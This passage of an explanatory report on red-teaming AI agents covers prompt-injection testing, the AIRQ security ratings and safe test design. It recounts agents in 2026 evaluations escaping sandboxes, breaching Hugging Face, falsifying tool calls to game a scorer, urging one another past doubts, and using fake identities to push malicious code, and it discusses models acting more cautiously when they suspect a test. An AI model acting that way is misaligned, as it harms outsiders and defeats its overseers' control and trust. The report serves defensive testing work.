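On the 50 high-risk tasks, warnings that Operator had detected a possible injection stopped 30 attacks, while ordinary requests for permission stopped three. A warning gives the user a reason to be suspicious, but an ordinary request may look like one more step in the task. This is especially true in an attack like Agentjacking, where the developer has just asked the agent to fix something and the harmful command looks like a repair.

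To find out whether people approve harmful requests, a team could ask volunteers to do normal work with the agent on a disposable machine, and plant an attack in a few of the tasks. It would record how many harmful requests they approve and how many harmless ones they had already approved that day, since attention may fade. The team should also check that the approval prompt shows the full command and the destination of the data, because a user can't make a good decision without them. Users would decide better still if the prompt showed when the idea for an action came from a web page. Invariant Labs noted that many Claude Desktop users turn the prompts off, so the test should include that setting.

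Users can also learn of an attack afterwards if the agent mentions it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) measures this in 1,200 runs, 50 for each combination of task, model and attack. Reviewers read every transcript and recorded separately whether the attacker fully achieved their goal and whether the agent's final answer warned the user about the planted text. Even after a theft, a warning lets the user revoke a stolen key sooner.

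Control runs, which leave out the injection, matter here as well. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* contains 300 screen-based tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out does damage because of the circumstances. An agent that deletes the wrong folder in such a task would probably also delete it in the control run.

### How the three zones compare

| | Code repository | Cloud service | Endpoint |
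|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the agent | Anyone who can open an issue or a pull request | Anyone who can email the company or fill in its forms | Anyone whose page, message, error report or project the agent opens |
| Whose authority it uses | The project's, sometimes including its release credentials | The employee's, or that of a service identity | That of the person logged in |
| How fast people can undo harm | Quickly for a merged change, but not for a release that people have installed | Quickly for changed records if there is a history, but not for leaked data | Quickly for files with a backup, but rarely for payments or leaked data |
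| Who is able to test | The maintainers, and outsiders with a copy of a public project | The customer for its own agents, and only the provider for shared systems | The user or employer, on a copy of the machine |

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers for every customer at once, but a flaw in a program on users' computers remains until each person updates it. A company may not know which employees have installed an agent. After an attack, someone also has to check each machine for lasting changes, such as the altered memory files in MemoryTrap.

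The user's computer is the easiest zone to test thoroughly, because a team can copy the whole machine, attack the copy and restore it within minutes. It is also the zone where a test that finds no successful attacks is least likely to have the same result on another machine, because two developers with the same agent may have different extensions, local services and saved logins. A newly installed virtual machine has almost none of these, so a team will learn more by testing a copy of a computer that somebody uses, with fake credentials in place of the real ones.

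Attackers can also move between zones. The developer's machine in Tenet's demonstration held GitHub tokens and cloud keys, so an outsider could use a false error report to get into the company's repositories and cloud accounts without attacking the agents there. When a team decides how deeply to test a coding assistant on a laptop, it should consider everything the laptop's credentials give access to.

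## What surveys, real attacks and accidents show about testing in practice

Outsiders can rarely see how a company tested its agent. In June 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov) reviewed the published evidence on 100 agents that companies already use. Only 17% of the credit it gave for defences rested on public evidence, such as research, code anyone can inspect or compliance documents. The other defences may work, and vendors may have tested them privately, but buyers can't check either of these things.

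### What the 11% figure means

The review, known as AIRQ, is also the source of a more alarming number. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) presents 11% as a pass rate, but the reviewers didn't attack any of the agents. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that a series of AI programs collects public documents about each agent, scores it and checks the scores against the evidence. People then review anything the programs flag and approve the final list. Each agent gets three scores, based on its default settings:

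- **Attack surface (A)**, up to 10, covers how easily someone could compromise the agent, for instance through outside data, memory or tools.
- **Blast radius (B)**, up to 10, covers how much damage a compromised agent could do.
- **Defence controls (D)**, up to 15, covers input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring, with up to 3 points each.

The first and third scores place the agent in one of four groups.

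| Group | Attack surface | Defence controls | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |

The 11% are the agents that had both adequate defences and a large attack surface, which AIRQ treats as a sign of capability. Another 33% met the same defence threshold but had smaller attack surfaces, so 44% were adequately defended by AIRQ's standard, four times the headline figure.

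The defence score also depends on what vendors publish. A control earns 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, at most 2 if the vendor merely documents it, and at most 1 if the reviewers have to infer it. An agent whose controls are all inferred can score no more than 5, however good they are. Adversa AI intends this to reward openness. But attacks demonstrated in published research raise the attack-surface score, so an agent that researchers have studied closely can look worse than an identical one that nobody has examined. Neelou and colleagues therefore advise buyers to treat a clean record as "unexamined, not safe".

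AIRQ combines the three scores into one:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher AIRQ score is supposed to mean lower risk, but the formula can give odd results. An agent with wide powers and weak defences (A = 8, B = 8, D = 3) scores about 5.2, which AIRQ labels "low risk". An agent with few inputs, little power and strong defences (A = 3, B = 2, D = 12) scores about 2.5, or "critical risk". This happens because AIRQ deliberately favours more capable agents, so its formula multiplies by the possible damage. The three separate scores would be more useful for deciding which agent to test first.

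Neelou and colleagues also found that 98 of the 100 agents combine private data, untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world. They conclude that one hostile document could compromise almost any of them. The combination shows what an attacker could gain if the model obeyed the document, but not how often it would obey. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, models obeyed in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model.

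Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) describes itself as the first independent rating of agent security, but the company sells red teaming for agents and benefits when they look poorly defended.

Some of the findings are still useful for planning tests. Coding agents and agents that control a computer had the largest attack surfaces and among the weakest defences, while office assistants were among the best defended. A vendor's security certificates had almost no correlation with its agent's defences, apart from monitoring, so a certificate is a poor substitute for a test. 38% of the agents could complete an irreversible action before any monitor could respond. For those agents, a test should measure how long an alert takes as well as whether one appears.

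### What attackers have done so far

According to Neelou and colleagues, most confirmed real-world attacks came through the software supply chain, meaning the packages, connectors and marketplaces that agents depend on. Their strongest example for agents that control a computer is a campaign of malicious add-ons that people installed hundreds of thousands of times and that stole large sums. Attacks in which planted text leads an agent through a series of harmful actions came mostly from laboratories and red teams.

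This matches the cases in earlier sections, where researchers carried out all the attacks on cloud agents, while the unauthorised release of Cline reached real users through a stolen publishing token. The pattern is a good reason to include packages and connectors in a test, but a weaker reason to neglect injections, because some may have succeeded without anyone recognising them. Many agents act under their user's identity, so a hijacked agent's actions appear in the logs as the user's. Neelou and colleagues point out that investigators then can't distinguish what the user did from what an attacker made the agent do.

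The searches of GitHub and live websites described earlier found many planted instructions, but they don't show how many agents obeyed them. In one unusual case, during a British government test in July 2026, an AI agent planted hidden instructions in a real software project, aimed at other companies' coding assistants.

Hijacking an AI tool may also be only one step in a larger attack, and the other steps may not need AI. For example, an attacker posing as a recruiter could trick an employee into giving up access to a company's systems, then use that access to reach the company's AI tool. A red team that tested only the tool would miss the trick used on the employee.

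### Tests that harmed or endangered outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The tests measured how well models could break into computer systems, so the agents had been asked to hack something, and they ran without some of the safeguards that released products have. A team checking whether an email assistant follows planted instructions runs a much smaller risk but faces some of the same design problems.

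#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises, in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

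Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Two of the researchers work for the evaluation group METR and one for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records to check how they had found those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found,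 so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

One warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests, but the people leading that response did not know how significant the message board was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Better detection would have helped, but OpenAI also lacked a reliable way to get a warning to someone who understood it and could stop the test.

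OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It said it would build stricter sandboxes, restrict internet access and use more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. It also plans regular automated security tests of its research systems and a central process for handling incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

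Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, though always on a small scale. The falsification was aimed at the scorer and did not appear to be meant to deceive people. Even so, a log that an agent can influence is weaker test evidence than one it can't reach. A team testing an email assistant can compare the assistant's log with the mail server's.

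The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

#### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

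In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but says that in several cases preventing harm depended on people being vigilant because there was no technical barrier to stop the agent.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It wanted to match what a human attacker would have and to let the agents download tools. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour,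 because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The evaluation itself was not being monitored, but AISI's general security monitoring then picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

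The 43 runs of Mythos 5 were not fully independent, because an agent left account details and instructions in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. Nine in 43 is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often a single isolated agent would do this. The same problem could distort an injection test if one run leaves behind a file or a saved memory that the next run reads.

#### Other cases

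Companies have disclosed further incidents from the same kind of test. Anthropic found four in evaluations built by a single outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found its models acting beyond the boundaries of their tests. In Anthropic's cases, it could have helped to try reaching an outside address from inside the sandbox before starting a run.

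### Why these were not hijackings

The agents that targeted Hugging Face and the software maintainer were pursuing tasks their testers had set, by means the testers had not approved. No outsider had planted instructions to target either one. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a "control incident", a category that excludes hijacking.

The distinction affects which defenses help. Training a model to ignore planted text would not have stopped an agent that was following its own plan to finish an exercise. Tight permissions and limits on outgoing traffic could have helped in either case, because they restrict an agent's actions regardless of what caused them.

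In OpenAI's incident, the agents also often adopted one another's goals without question, which resembles hijacking. When one agent stopped because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. This was still not a hijacking, because the second agent was part of the same evaluation and no attacker controlled it. But an attacker who could write to such a message board might well find the agents easy to redirect, so teams that test several agents together could include messages from an attacker posing as another agent.

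### Running a test safely

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover every stage of an incident, from preparation to public reporting. Australia's cyber security agency published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers tests where an agent can run code or use credentials, or where testers have switched off a model's safeguards. Both documents came out after the July incidents, and much of their advice addresses what went wrong. The table pairs some of this advice with the problems it would have reduced.

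| Problem in a test | Precaution | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach outsiders | Allow only listed addresses, through a gateway that someone monitors | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| One run affects another | Use each environment once and block unintended channels between agents | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| The agent doesn't know the limits | State the scope and the restrictions in its instructions | NIST, NSA and CISA |
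| The task has no permitted solution | Check that the intended route works | AISI |
| Staff see an alert but don't stop the test | Define in advance what counts as an incident, and practise the response | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Stopping the test takes too long | Try out the emergency shutdown before it is needed | *Securing AI testing environments* |
| Stolen credentials remain useful | Issue credentials that expire quickly and are easy to revoke | *Securing AI testing environments* |

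Instructions are worth including because they take little effort, but they can't be the main protection. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise tell testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors.

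The three US agencies also recommend recording near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. The message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May would have been a useful one to record. The agencies also recommend checking that monitors work, keeping evidence, and confirming that containment is sound before restarting. OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July after fixing the problems it knew about, and the agents soon found other ways through.

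Automated attackers need particular care because a model trained to find injections is itself an agent built to break things, which makes it more like the agents in the July tests than an email assistant is. The agencies advise using AI for red teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. The team should also limit the attacker's attempts and let it report failure, since it may face a target it can't beat, and much of the activity at OpenAI came from agents that kept trying to solve impossible exercises.

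Organisers of public competitions also have to decide what to do with attacks that work. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena gave entrants no live account to damage, and its organisers published only attacks that had failed on every closed model. This restriction on publication made the public collection safer but much less useful for testing leading models.

### Realistic permissions make failures costly

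AISI sensibly allowed internet access, because an agent without it might have failed an exercise that a real attacker could complete, and the test would have understated the danger. Injection tests can understate danger in the same way. AgentDojo missed most of the attacks that worked in live GitHub workflows, largely because its simulated command line had no real credentials to steal. More realistic permissions would have exposed those attacks, but attacks that obtained real credentials could also have done damage outside the test.

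The team can avoid much of this conflict by testing the agent's real permissions on invented data. Suppose a company wants to know whether its email assistant would forward a contract to a stranger. A simulated mail tool would show whether the assistant tried to send it, but not whether the company's mail rules would have blocked it. Using an employee's account would answer both questions but could leak a real contract. The team could instead create a test account with the same rules and permissions, fill it with invented documents, and use a recipient address that the team controls. It could then observe a complete attack without exposing real documents. A gateway would hold any message to another address and record the attempt.

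Other tests have already worked this way. LivePI used a real cryptocurrency wallet holding only a limited sum, and the GitHub experiments used temporary repositories. AISI is also trying network controls in its cyber exercises, which it hopes will limit what agents can reach while keeping the tests realistic.

Some of the risk is harder to remove. A test account has no real colleagues, so it can't show whether an employee would approve the assistant's request. Adding employees makes the test more informative but means deceiving people who may act on what they read. An agent with a browser also needs real websites, or very good copies, and a copied site may lack the feature an attacker would use. The team has to decide whether the extra information from using real employees or websites justifies the risk, and AISI's experience suggests repeating that decision for each new model. AISI now requires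 staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

The harm a failure does also depends on how quickly someone can stop it. A team watching the run can give the agent more freedom than a team that reads the logs the next morning. If an agent can complete an irreversible action within seconds, even someone watching constantly may be too slow to stop it, so an automatic block has to be in place beforehand.

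### When the model suspects a test

Containment can also make a test easier to recognise. An inbox with twelve tidy messages, invented companies and no history doesn't look real. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, it will perform better in testing than in use.

A model that recognises tests can seem much safer than it is. Suppose it obeys planted text in 10% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured attack success rate is 4%. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the rate in real use would still be 10%. A measured improvement between model versions could therefore come entirely from better test recognition.

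A case of this kind arose when AISI replayed the July incident in simulation. Newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5 had, but mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the change. Both explanations could be true, and the attack rate alone can't distinguish between them.

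An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also be used to excuse a failure. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, during the original incident, the Mythos 5 agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers it was targeting as part of the exercise. One might conclude that the agent meant no harm and would have behaved well had it understood that the developers were real.

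Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give reasons to doubt this. In their replays, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The targets really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct despite its invalid arguments. But a user can't count on a deployed agent to believe that its surroundings are real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

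A failed injection test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one. An assistant that forwards a contract from an artificial inbox can be hijacked, whether or not it detected that the inbox was artificial. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have resisted the attack or only detected the test.

Testers can look for signs that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If they have access to its reasoning, they can compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't, but this will miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it. They can also deliver the same attack in an obviously artificial inbox and in one modelled closely on an employee's mail. A higher attack success rate in the realistic inbox would suggest that the artificial test understated the model's vulnerability, although the extra messages might also have distracted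 the model.

Exercises after release give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. With the organisation's agreement, a red team can send a planted message to an assistant while it does ordinary work for an employee. The message should try to trigger a forbidden action that does no harm if it succeeds, such as sending a fake access code to an address the team controls.
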